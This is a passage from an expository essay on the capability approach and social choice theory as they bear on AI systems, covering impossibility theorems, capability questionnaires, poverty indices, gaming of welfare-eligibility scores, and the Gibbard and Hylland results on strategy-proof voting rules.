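The economists Pattanaik and Xu (2007) show in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* that letting people's own values influence how much each capability counts, even a little, conflicts with *weak dominance*, although both seem natural. Under weak dominance, if one person does better than another on some functionings and worse on none, the first person's standard of living is at least as high as the second's, whatever either of them values. *Minimal relativism* requires some respect for differences between people's evaluations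 or between the norms of their communities. Pattanaik and Xu's more general paper, *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (2008), explains the conflict in terms of two further conditions, transitivity and continuity.

Suppose Ann values health more and Ben values education more. Out of respect for their values, the planner judges that Ann is better off with scores of 6 for health and 4 for education than with 4 and 6, and that the opposite is true of Ben. By continuity, a tiny reduction in the better life's scores doesn't reverse either judgment. The planner must then accept all of the following:

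1. Ann with (5.9, 3.9) is better off than Ann with (4, 6), by her values.
2. Ann with (4, 6) is at least as well off as Ben with (3.9, 5.9), by dominance.
3. Ben with (3.9, 5.9) is better off than Ben with (6, 4), by his values.
4. Ben with (6, 4) is at least as well off as Ann with (5.9, 3.9), by dominance.

The comparisons form a circle, so they can't all belong to a transitive ranking. The planner could use the same weights for everyone, which gives up relativism. Or the planner could judge a person's standard of living to be lower because of their values, even when they do better on every functioning, which gives up dominance. Using values only to break exact ties would give up continuity, since the slightest difference in health could then override them.

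The general version also applies to combinations of utilities and capabilities. A planner might follow the Pareto principle whenever one option is better for some people and worse for nobody, and consult capabilities only when people's interests conflict. This seemingly modest addition to welfare economics leads to the same circle, because the Pareto principle is a dominance principle in which people's utilities are the dimensions.

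### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

The scores in these examples assume that we can measure every capability in the same way. But life expectancy has a true zero and a meaningful unit, while the quality of someone's friendships may allow only a ranking from worse to better. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya in which the dimensions fall into at least two groups, each with its own kind of scale and no comparisons between groups. The theorem concerns rules whose rankings never change under permissible rescalings within each group. If such a rule also satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto indifference, independence, weak Pareto and continuity, then one group determines every ranking, and the other dimensions don't even break ties.

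Suppose, for example, that a rule ranks lives by multiplying years of good health by a grade for friendships. A life with 60 healthy years and grade 2 scores 120, and a life with 40 healthy years and grade 4 scores 160, so the second ranks higher. But if the grades indicate only an order, we could relabel grade 4 as 2.5, which would lower the second life's score to 100 and reverse the ranking.

Hedden and Nebel respond by rejecting the requirement about rescaling. They argue, as Nebel did for utilities, that it confuses a change of units with a real change in how things are. A rule can attach weights to the quantities themselves. For example, it might count one healthy year as much as 30 points on a literacy test. Someone who measures life in months would write this as 2.5 points per month, and no ranking would change. This makes aggregation possible, but it doesn't show that 30 is the right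 number. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular method of aggregation, and they doubt that a single method suits every concept.

### Ranking sets of opportunities

So far each person has had one list of functionings, but a capability set contains many lists, so planners would have to rank whole sets. In 1990 Pattanaik and Xu proved that three simple conditions on freedom of choice imply that one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it contains more options. By that standard, a choice among two identical red buses and a blue bus offers more freedom than a choice between a train and a blue bus. Sen objected that counting also ignores the quality of the options, since three dreadful options would provide as much freedom as three excellent ones.

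One alternative is to value each set by its best option. But if fasting is the best option for a religious person, the value of their set doesn't fall when every other option disappears. The method then fails to distinguish fasting from starving, which is what sets were meant to do.

Capability sets also depend on what other people do. If a clinic has one spare wheelchair, either of two patients could use it, but not both at once, so adding up what each person could do separately would overstate what the group can do. Work on combining different people's capability sets into a social choice is still at an early stage. The handbook chapter *Social Choice and the Capability Approach* (2020) offers only "preliminary ideas".

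### Is a partial ranking enough?

Sen answers many of these problems by arguing that an index can be useful without ranking everything. A planner can treat uncertain weights as Sen treated uncertain exchange rates between people's utilities, and rank one life above another only if it scores higher under every reasonable set of weights.

Suppose reasonable people give health between 40% and 55% of the weight and education the rest, and a policy could give someone health and education scores of (6, 4), (5, 6) or (8, 2). The planner can choose (5, 6) because it is best at every weight in this range, even though the other two remain unranked. Severe deprivation is often easy to identify in this way, because being starving, illiterate and housebound is worse than being free of all three under any reasonable weights.

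A partial ranking can satisfy all the conditions that Khmelnitskaya's theorem combines except completeness, though Hedden and Nebel favor keeping completeness. A partial ranking helps less with the Pattanaik–Xu theorem, which doesn't assume completeness. If the planner still makes the two judgments about Ann and Ben based on their different values, the circle returns. A partial ranking avoids the circle only by leaving those cases unranked. As with uncertain exchange rates, an AI that has to act then needs a further rule for the unranked pairs.

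### Combining capabilities with utilities

Since Sen thinks that utilities still matter, planners will often want to use both kinds of information. Roberts shows that how they can do so depends on which comparisons they can make between people's utilities. The results keep independence and an unrestricted domain, and exclude dictators and rules that treat higher utility as bad:

| Comparisons between people's utilities | How facts about capabilities can enter |
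|---|---|
| None | They decide alone |
| Gains only | They decide alone or don't count |
| Levels only | They select the position that counts, such as the worst-off or the median |
| Gains and levels | They set each person's weight |
| Levels relative to a fixed yardstick | They can add points to total utility or subtract them |

The second row may be surprising, since comparing gains is enough for utilitarianism. Suppose a planner gives Ann and Dan equal weight if the town has ramps, but gives Dan 70% of the weight if it doesn't. Their utilities are 4 and 6 with ramps, and 4 and 5 without. The weighted averages are 5 and 4.7, so the planner chooses ramps. But if only gains are comparable, the zero of Dan's scale is arbitrary, and we can add 10 to both of his utilities. The averages become 10 and 11.7, so the planner now rejects the ramps.

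Capabilities therefore let a planner avoid comparing utilities only if they replace utilities altogether. A planner who wants to balance what people can do against what they want must be able to compare people's utility levels. A simple trade-off between the two requires the fixed yardstick in the last row, which is more information than utilitarianism requires.

### Proposals for AI

Gabriel considers six possible targets for AI: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Capabilities fall under interests, as one account of what makes a person's life go well. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about what it is rational to want, and that an AI that respects these elements would be less likely to help people harm themselves or others. But Gabriel considers interests an incomplete target because they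 don't settle how to trade one person's interests against another's, or whether future people and animals count. Gabriel ultimately favors fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

Later proposals apply the capability approach to individual AI systems. In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), Alex John London and Hoda Heidari use it to define when a system truly benefits the people it affects, and to distinguish this from paternalism, deception and exploitation. Ratti and Graves propose auditing medical AI to identify which central capabilities a tool affects and which conversion factors people need to benefit from it. For example, a tool that predicts the course of an illness may do little for patients who can't reach a clinic.

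An audit can find such problems without an exact index. It gives less guidance when a tool expands one capability but restricts another, or helps some patients but harms others, because these cases require weights for the capabilities and a rule for combining people's claims. Nussbaum's thresholds would settle some of these cases by giving priority to anyone below the minimum, but someone would first have to specify that minimum.

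Many of a chatbot's everyday decisions raise the opposite difficulty. A capability index would leave most candidate answers tied, because the tone or length of an answer rarely changes what anyone is able to do. Developers could use preferences only to break these ties, but then the smallest difference in capabilities would outweigh everything that users want. If preferences count for more than that, the AI again needs comparable utilities.

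## Can an AI find out what people are able to do and be?

Dan may stay at home because he likes it there or because his town has no ramps, and a record of his movements would be the same in both cases. A capability set includes options that a person never takes, so behavior shows only part of it. To learn the rest, an AI could ask people what they are able to do or infer it from their circumstances. Social scientists have tried both, mostly to evaluate health care and to decide who should receive aid.

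### Asking people directly

The best-developed questionnaires are the ICECAP family, which British health economists designed to evaluate health and social care. The adult version, ICECAP-A, covers stability, attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each one, people choose among four levels, from full capability to none. The top level for autonomy, for example, is "I am able to be completely independent." *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* (Keeley, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2015) reports that the developers identified the five areas by interviewing 36 people and settled the wording in 18 more interviews.

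The weights come from a separate experiment, which Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) report in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*. They showed each of 413 British adults 16 imaginary lives. Each life had one level for each of the five areas, and people picked the best and worst thing about it. How often people picked a level as best or worst determines its value, on a scale from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability. Attachment and stability each account for about 22% of the scale, and the other three areas for about 18% each.

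People placed the most value on moving out of the lowest levels. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* gives the values for ICECAP-O, the version for older people. Moving from no love and friendship to a little adds 0.147 to the score, while moving from a lot to all one wants adds only 0.021. Adding up scores therefore already gives some priority to people who are badly off in one area.

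How often people choose an option depends on how consistently they choose as well as on what they prefer, so Flynn and colleagues fitted a model with two levels of consistency. With it, they also found two groups with different preferences, but they averaged the groups' values into a single set of weights for the questionnaire.

Answers are fairly stable. *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014) repeated the questionnaire after two weeks and found moderate consistency, somewhat below that of a standard health questionnaire. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* (Proud, McLoughlin and Kinghorn, 2019) reviewed a decade of studies of the older people's version and found that its scores generally relate to other measures as expected and respond to changes in people's lives, though there is evidence of problems with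 what its questions cover.

It is less clear whether the answers describe capabilities or functionings. Al‐Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, asked 943 people in the UK to report both. The two were the same in 86% of answers. Capability was higher in 12%, most often for achievement, and functioning was higher in 2%, which is logically impossible. Among people who answered every question, a third reported higher capability than functioning in at least one area.

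Perhaps most people do take up the love and enjoyment available to them, so their capability and functioning really match. Or perhaps people find it hard to imagine what they could do but don't, and describe their actual lives when asked about either. The data fit both explanations. The distinction still matters for policy, because capability varied more with education and functioning varied more with health. A planner's priorities may therefore depend on which measure they use.

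Self-reports also bring back the problem of adaptation. If Dan has stopped thinking about the places he can't reach, he may report that he is completely independent. The scale also gives little information about people who are doing well. In the Hungarian survey *Capability of well-being*, the average score was 0.89, and the top level was the most common answer in four of the five areas.

### Counting deprivations

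Another approach is to look for specific deprivations that an interviewer can ask about or observe. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed the counting method behind the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme and an Oxford research group have published since 2010. The index covers ten indicators:

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
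|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

Each indicator has its own cut-off, such as every school-age child attending school. A household's score is the total weight of the indicators on which it falls short, and the household counts as poor if the score is at least one third.

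Suppose a family has a child out of school, cooks with wood and has no electricity. Its score is 3/18 + 1/18 + 1/18 = 5/18, or about 28%, so it doesn't count as poor. If the house also has an earth floor, the score rises to 6/18, exactly one third, and the family counts as poor.

The index for a whole population is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. If 40% of people are poor and their average score is 50%, the index is 0.20. When a poor family loses its electricity, the index rises even though the number of poor people stays the same.

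The method checks only whether a household falls below each cut-off, so it can combine years of schooling with types of toilet without putting them on a common scale. But it ignores how far below the cut-off a household is. It also records functionings and possessions, not capabilities, so a family that prefers to cook with wood looks as deprived as one that can't afford gas. Few people would choose the severe deprivations in the index, so this error is probably small. It would be larger for capabilities such as play or political participation, which many people have but don't use.

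### Who chooses the list and the weights?

*The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* notes that Nussbaum intended her list of ten for every context, while Sen preferred lists made for particular contexts. Sen also wanted the public to settle these lists by discussion. ICECAP-A is closer to Sen's view, since its areas came from interviews and its weights from a survey, but the survey's respondents chose without hearing anyone else's reasons. The designers of the poverty index themselves decided to weight health, education and living standards equally.

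These choices determine who gets help. A family with wood fuel, an earth floor, poor sanitation and no electricity scores 4/18, or 22%, and doesn't count as poor. If all ten indicators had equal weight, it would score 40% and count as poor.

An AI could run a consultation that shows people such consequences, asks for their reasons and shares those reasons with others. Some evidence suggests that language models can help groups reach agreement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and a model drafted statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and selected one with a voting rule. The model then revised the statement after members criticized it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56%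 of the time.

A similar process could produce a list of capabilities that a group endorses. It would still need a rule to combine people's views, because the system used a voting rule on predicted rankings. People can also agree on a statement more easily than on weights. For example, two people can endorse "health and education matter" and still disagree about which family to help.

### Asking for reasons as well as preferences

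*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that AI systems need a richer account of what people value than preferences can provide. If someone puts their career before their relationships, their preference ranking is the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which represent why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. An AI assessing people's capabilities needs this kind of information, which a record of their choices lacks. If an interviewer asks Dan why he stays at home, his answer may reveal whether he has any alternative.

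Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, who co-wrote the paper, had already tried to collect such information in 2024, when they tested a method called moral graph elicitation on a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot asked participants how ChatGPT should respond to a contentious request, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. It then helped them describe what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, and summarized this as a "values card". Participants also read stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another and judged whether those people had become wiser. Their judgments form a graph that shows which values participants consider wiser in which situations.

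About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

These figures measure approval of the process, not whether the cards describe people's values accurately. The graph is built from pairwise judgments, so it shows which of two values people consider wiser but not how much weight each should get. An AI could use this kind of interview to find out which capabilities matter to people and why, but it would need other evidence for the weights. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

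### Records, sensors and privacy

An AI could avoid interviews by predicting people's circumstances from data they already generate. In 2015 Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues used phone records to predict the wealth of individual Rwandans, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with wealth measured in a survey. Phone data were much less informative in Kenya, where *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) found that calls and texts explained only about 3% of the variation in people's incomes. The paper attributes this to a small, fairly uniform group of users and a short observation period.

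An AI could know Dan's exact income and still not know whether he can board a bus. Data from his phone could show that he never takes one, but this is again a functioning, and doesn't show whether he is able to.

This kind of monitoring is a serious intrusion on privacy. The Kenyan app recorded more than 1,000 indicators, including calls, texts, use of other apps, battery charging and Wi-Fi connections. Removing names gives limited protection. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users. The Kenyan participants agreed to the monitoring and received payment for it, but someone who needs aid to feed their children can't easily refuse. Monitoring can also reduce the capabilities it is supposed to measure, because people may not feel free to write to whoever they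 like if an AI reads their messages.

For many capabilities, an AI can learn more by examining a person's surroundings than by watching the person. Maps and timetables show whether a wheelchair user could get from Dan's street to a clinic, even if Dan never goes. Of the conversion factors Ratti and Graves describe, these sources reveal more about the social and environmental ones than the personal ones, which Dan would still have to disclose. But telling an AI once that he uses a wheelchair reveals far less about him than letting it follow his movements.

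### Gaming the score

Such facts are also easier to verify than reported feelings. An inspector can see that the bus has no ramp, but nobody can confirm that Dan is as unhappy as he says. Checking everything for everyone is expensive, so governments and companies often rely on proxies that are easy to record, which gives people a reason to change the proxies.

In the 1990s, Colombia's government began to score families from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on their housing, utilities, education and household composition. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that when local officials received the scoring formula, sharply fewer people began to score just above the cutoff than just below it. This gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

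In a 2010 working version of the article, Camacho and Conover also searched for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They identified about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records, 97% of them below the line. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. The scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers, not just the score. Some families also hid possessions, but these patterns suggest cheating by officials. An AI that guards only against dishonest applicants would miss this kind of fraud, though an AI could easily search for duplicate answers.

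In Georgia, households themselves manipulated their welfare scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a program whose cash payments fall in steps as a household's score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. Households could ask for a new assessment, and about 30% of those just above 65,000 did so, compared with about 10% of those just below. Requests didn't jump at the smaller steps, which suggests that reducing payments gradually would give people less reason to manipulate their scores.

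The households that had asked for a second assessment were much less likely to have livestock when it took place, but their land and housing hadn't changed. By a conservative estimate, the manipulation added 25% to what the government had initially spent on the group studied. Some families may have sold their animals instead of hiding them. If so, they gave up something that widened their options so that they would score as deprived.

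People can also change their answers without changing their behavior. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites an experiment in Indonesia in which a new census question about flat-screen TVs led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. The original research found no change in actual TV sales.

### A score that anticipates gaming

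Keeping the formula secret makes gaming harder, but it also prevents people from understanding or contesting decisions about them. Björkegren and colleagues tested an alternative with 1,557 Kenyans: they estimated how easily people could change each behavior and built this into the score. Suppose a score pays β for each unit of some behavior, and changing the behavior by Δ units costs a person ½cΔ². The person gains most by choosing

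$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

To estimate c for each behavior, the researchers offered randomly chosen rewards, such as a small payment for every incoming call. Text messaging was easy to change, with a c of 0.035, and outgoing calls were harder, at 0.48. An ordinary formula for predicting income subtracted 0.395 cents per text sent and added 0.625 cents per call made. Under the model, a typical person would respond to this formula by sending about 11 fewer texts a week but making only 1.3 more calls. The manipulation-resistant formula therefore cut the penalty per text to 0.107 cents and kept most of the reward for calls.

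The researchers then told participants that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some participants saw the formula and others did not. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics tested:

| Formula | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
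| Manipulation-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised the error by 23% compared with keeping it secret, while disclosing the resistant formula raised it by 9.3% over the same baseline. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas was within the margin of error. Average payments were themselves under $4, so even the better formula was far from accurate. The experiment shows that a designer can limit the damage from gaming, but it doesn't establish that phones are a good guide to people's circumstances.

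Measuring how hard each behavior is to fake takes a large experiment. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues instead asked people hypothetical questions about it. Their model predicts that a formula based on the answers would achieve about 80% of the improvement for income, but none for scores on an intelligence test.

People also differ in how easily they can game a score. In the model, someone near the top of the range has about twice the gaming ability of someone near the bottom, so gaming can move aid toward people who are good at it and away from people in greater need.

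A formula that is hard to game may need different weights from those a public consultation would choose. Livestock may matter greatly to what a rural family can do, but if it is easy to hide, such a formula will give it little weight. To reconcile the two, designers could visit a sample of households, measure their capabilities carefully and score them with the publicly chosen weights. An AI could then learn to predict those scores for other households from facts that are harder to fake.

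## Does richer information remove the reason to misreport?

Letting people report how strongly they feel does not remove the reason to misreport. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers ranked ballots, but Gibbard's original result was more general and applies to these richer reports too. Strength of feeling is also easy to exaggerate because nobody can check it, whereas a household that wants to look poorer to a welfare office has to hide its livestock.

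### Gibbard's general theorem

A game form specifies what each person may do and which outcome follows from each combination of actions. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, calls these actions strategies, and they can be rankings, scores or anything else. As Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard*, a strategy is dominant for someone if, whatever the others do, it serves that person's goals at least as well as any other strategy. A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant strategy for every ranking of the outcomes they might hold. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, who can bring about any of those outcomes by choosing the right strategy.

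A conversation with an AI is also a game form, in which a strategy is a complete plan for how to reply to anything the AI might ask. Suppose everyone had a dominant plan for each ranking they might hold. A developer could then replace the conversation with a questionnaire that asks for each person's ranking and carries out the matching plan automatically. Nobody could gain by entering a false ranking, so the questionnaire would have a dictator, and that person would also be a dictator in the conversation.

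A related argument shows that a strategy-proof rule of this kind can't respond to strength of preference. Suppose Ann values A, B and C either at 10, 7 and 0 or at 10, 1 and 0. She ranks the options the same way in both cases, and when a rule picks one option for certain, only her ranking determines which result she prefers. If her honest ballots in the two cases led to different winners, she would prefer the same winner in both, so in one case she would gain by submitting the ballot from the other. A strategy-proof rule must therefore pick the same winner for both ballots.

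### A truthful ranking with a false score

Suppose three voters score three options from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 22 | 10 |

Cardinal ballots let people lie about the strength of their preferences as well as the order. If everyone is honest, B wins. But if voter 1 lowers B's score from 7 to 1, A wins by 20 to 16. Voter 1 still ranks A first, B second and C third, so this ballot would be honest if it recorded only a ranking.

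Lying doesn't always help voter 1. Voter 2 could respond by lowering A's score from 6 to 1, and B would win again by 16 to 15. If the other voters' scores had instead added up to 3 for A, 12 for B and 15 for C, voter 1's honest ballot would make B win with 19 points. The false ballot would leave A and B with 13 each and elect C, voter 1's least favorite. Voter 1's best ballot depends on what the others do, and Gibbard's theorem implies that this problem arises under every rule without a dictator, as long as three or more options can win.

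### Adding chance

The theorem assumes that chance plays no role in the outcome, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random. A rule could use people's reports to set the probability of each response. Someone deciding whether to lie would then have to compare lotteries over responses, so the strength of their preferences would matter.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied voting rules that use chance, for ranked ballots without ties. One strategy-proof rule picks a random ballot and chooses its top option. Another picks two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard considered both unattractive, but proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules like these. In each part of the mixture, either only one person can affect the result or only two fixed options can win.

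Drawing two options at random may produce a pair that everyone dislikes. If a rule must never pick an option that everyone ranks below some other option, and there are at least three options, only random dictatorships remain. Each person has a fixed chance of becoming the dictator, whose favorite then wins:

$$P(x) = \sum_{i:\ x \text{ is } i\text{'s favorite}} \beta_i$$

Here β_i is person i's chance of becoming the dictator, and these chances add up to 1.

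Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result about mixtures to any finite set of possible messages, such as whole-number scores. Aanund Hylland settled the case of full cardinal utilities in an unpublished 1980 paper. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) states his theorem for cases with at least three options, where each person has a single favorite and an option that is everyone's favorite must win for certain (*unanimity*). Under these conditions, a rule that takes people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and returns a lottery is strategy-proof if and only if it is a random dictatorship. A strategy-proof rule can therefore use only each person's favorite, however precisely it asks people to report their utilities.

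A strategy-proof rule can respond to strength of preference if it doesn't have to choose an option that is everyone's favorite. For example, an AI could draw one person at random and let them choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Someone with utilities of 10, 7 and 0 for A, B and C would take B, and someone with utilities of 10, 1 and 0 would take the toss, so this rule is strategy-proof and responds to strength. But A would win at most half the time, even if it were everyone's favorite. The rule also jumps from the toss to B when the person's utility for B passes the midpoint between their utilities for A and C. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove that any strategy-proof rule that meets a continuity condition excluding such jumps must ignore strength of preference, even if people can hold only some kinds of preferences.

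### Why strengths drop out

Dutta and colleagues start their proof with two people. Suppose Ann's favorite is A, while Ben values B at 1, A at 0.99 and C at 0. Ben can get A for certain by claiming it is his favorite, because the rule always picks an option that everyone ranks first. If the rule gives him no reason to lie, an honest report must therefore be worth at least 0.99 to him on average, so C can have at most a 1% chance. As Ben's values for A and B get closer, the maximum chance of C falls to zero.

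Ann then cares only about how likely A is compared with B. If reporting different preference strengths made A more likely, she would report them whatever she really felt, so A's probability can't depend on the strengths she reports. Further steps show that Ann's favorite gets the same share of the probability whichever two options are involved, and Ben's favorite gets the rest. Suppose each share is 50%.

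The remaining case is a rule that sometimes picks a compromise. Suppose Ann's favorite is A and Ben's is B, both like C almost as much, and the rule gives C a 20% chance and A and B 40% each. Now suppose Ann's true favorite is C, she likes A almost as much, and B is worth nothing to her. If she reports this honestly, her favorite differs from Ben's and he likes hers almost as much as his own, so C and B each get 50%. If she instead claims that A is her favorite and C a close second, she has a 60% chance of getting A or C, so she gains by lying.

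To prevent this, A and C together can have at most a 50% chance. The same reasoning about Ben limits B and C together to 50%. Since the three probabilities add up to 100%, C must have no chance. Under a strategy-proof rule, liking an option more can never make it less likely, so C also has no chance when Ann and Ben like it less. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by first treating two people as one.

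In an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) credit John Hegeman with noticing that this proof's argument about equal shares swaps two limits without justification. They could repair it only by adding an assumption, for example that an option everyone likes least never wins. The theorem doesn't depend on the repair, because Hylland had already proved it another way. Nandeibam (2013), in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*, gives a separate proof that also allows ties.

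### What random dictatorship costs

Random dictatorship treats people equally if everyone has the same chance of becoming the dictator. But Dutta and colleagues give an example in which 1,000 people each have a different favorite and all share the same second choice, which random dictatorship never picks. If people value their favorite at 1, the second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0, the second choice would provide a total utility of 900, while any dictator's favorite would provide 1. Everyone would prefer the second choice to the lottery. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a rule for ranked ballots gives no one a reason to misreport and never produces a lottery that everyone would trade for another, it must be an ordinary dictatorship.

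The proof of Hylland's theorem relies on people who are almost indifferent between their top two options. Dutta and colleagues show that a strategy-proof rule can give a compromise some chance of being chosen if nobody can have preferences like that. In their example with two people and three options, suppose each person's second choice is always worth at least 0.1 less than their favorite, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule can then give a compromise up to a 9% chance when both people value it at 0.5 or more. This maximum shrinks to zero as the minimum gap does. The gap has to exist in people's actual preferences, so a developer can't create it by offering a coarser rating scale.

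Large majorities don't help much either. If 90 of 100 people share a favorite, an equal random dictatorship picks it 90% of the time. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) proves that when people may be nearly indifferent between their top two options, no strategy-proof rule that avoids unanimously inferior options can guarantee a noticeably higher probability. Ties are another problem, and they matter for chatbots because users often don't care which of several paraphrases they get. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof.

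A designer could instead accept that people's best reports depend on what they expect from others. In *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, Börgers and Smith (2011) examine this option for two people, without assuming anything about their beliefs about each other. They find a mechanism that, by each person's own expectations, is never worse than random dictatorship and is sometimes better. But those expectations may be wrong. Given people's actual preferences, any mechanism that sometimes produces a higher total of range-normalized utilities than random dictatorship must sometimes produce a lower one, though it may still produce a higher total in most cases.

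### Comparisons between private utilities

Comparing people's gains or levels was enough to escape Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't help here, because Gibbard's theorem also applies to rules that use such comparisons. Suppose that everyone's utilities are on a common scale, and that Ann's are either 10, 7 and 0 or 1, 0.7 and 0. She has ten times as much at stake in the first case, but, as in Jevons's objection, her choices are the same in both. If an AI gives her a better result when she reports the larger numbers, she will report them in either case. False answers about her own trade-offs at least have consequences for her, but inflating all her numbers by the same factor misrepresents none of those trade-offs, so it can only help her.

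An AI can remove the reason to misreport if it can find out what is at stake for people without asking them. In the Pell Grant example, suppose half the students would gain 3 from a mention of the grant and the other half would lose 1. If the AI asks students how much they care, everyone has a reason to give the most extreme answer, and the result is a tie. If financial records show which students depend on aid, the AI can give their votes three times the weight and mention the grant. No student can gain by voting falsely, because their weight doesn't depend on how they vote.

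With three or more options, verifying the weights doesn't by itself remove the reason to misreport, because people still have to report their preferences and Gibbard's theorem applies to those reports. Independent information solves the problem if it replaces the reports, as an index of capabilities could, or if it rules out enough possible preferences. For example, if the AI knows that everyone's preferences follow a single line, it can choose the median favorite. It could also choose a random dictator, giving people with more at stake a higher chance of selection. All of these methods require facts that people can't easily fake, and such facts reveal little about private tastes. Payments can also discourage exaggeration by making strong claims costly.

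### Do people need to know how others vote?

Vlek notes that Gibbard's theorem doesn't mean people are always in a position to manipulate. They may not know how others will vote, may not work out how to manipulate the vote, or may have too much integrity to try. The first of these applies to most users of an AI, who have never seen anyone else's feedback.

However, a voter can expect to gain by exaggerating scores even with no idea what others think. Suppose voter 1 is one of many voters and again values A, B and C at 10, 7 and 0. An extra point for B matters only if B is almost tied for first place. If the tie is with A, the point may lower voter 1's utility by 3, and if it is with C, the point may raise it by 7. If voter 1 knows nothing about the other voters and treats both ties as equally likely, each extra point raises expected utility, so B should get the full 10. If a tie with A is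 more than 7/3 times as likely as a tie with C, B should get 0. If it is exactly 7/3 times as likely, the two effects balance, and an honest 7 does no better than 0 or 10.

Some information about how strongly voters feel survives, because a voter is more likely to give 10 to an option they value at 7 than to one they value at 2. But the ballot no longer shows whether they value an option at 7 or at 9.

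Large groups weaken the incentive to misreport, since one ballot among a million almost never changes the result. Even a mild dislike of lying could outweigh the expected gain. But exaggeration usually has no downside for the voter, and it can still change the result in a large group if many people do it. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 2 points and 40% prefer B to A by 5. For every 100 people, honest scores favor A by 120 points among its supporters and B by 200 among its supporters, so B wins. If everyone gives their favorite 10 and the other option 0, A wins by 600 to 400, however large the group.

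### Can strategic voting be good?

Lehtinen argues that strategic voting is usually beneficial. In Lehtinen's models, it led to the option with the highest total utility more often than sincere voting did, under every common voting rule studied. The reason is that widely acceptable options attract strategic votes more easily than options with passionate supporters and many opponents. Suppose 100 people each vote for one option and have these utilities:

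| Number of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 35 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Total utility | 435 | 775 | 250 |

If everyone votes for their favorite, A wins with 40 votes. But C's supporters know C is unlikely to win, and they like B almost as much as C, so they may vote for B, which would then win with 60 votes. If they had valued B at only 1, more of them might have voted for C anyway. Their strategic votes therefore reflect the strength of their preferences, which they aren't asked to report.

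This is a good reply to the view that every false vote does harm, and Lehtinen thinks voters don't need especially precise information for it to work. But it mainly supports strategic voting under rules that collect too little information. If people report comparable utilities honestly, adding them up finds the option with the highest total, so false reports can't improve the result. Voter 1's lie in the earlier example reduces the total from 22 to 20. Lehtinen acknowledges that score voting is highly manipulable and that few social choice theorists therefore expect it to find the best option reliably.

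The defense also fits poorly with the point that AI users know little about one another. C's supporters helped B because they had some idea of who could win. Users who rate chatbot responses in isolation can still exaggerate, but they have no similar way to coordinate on a compromise.

### Evidence from elections and feedback platforms

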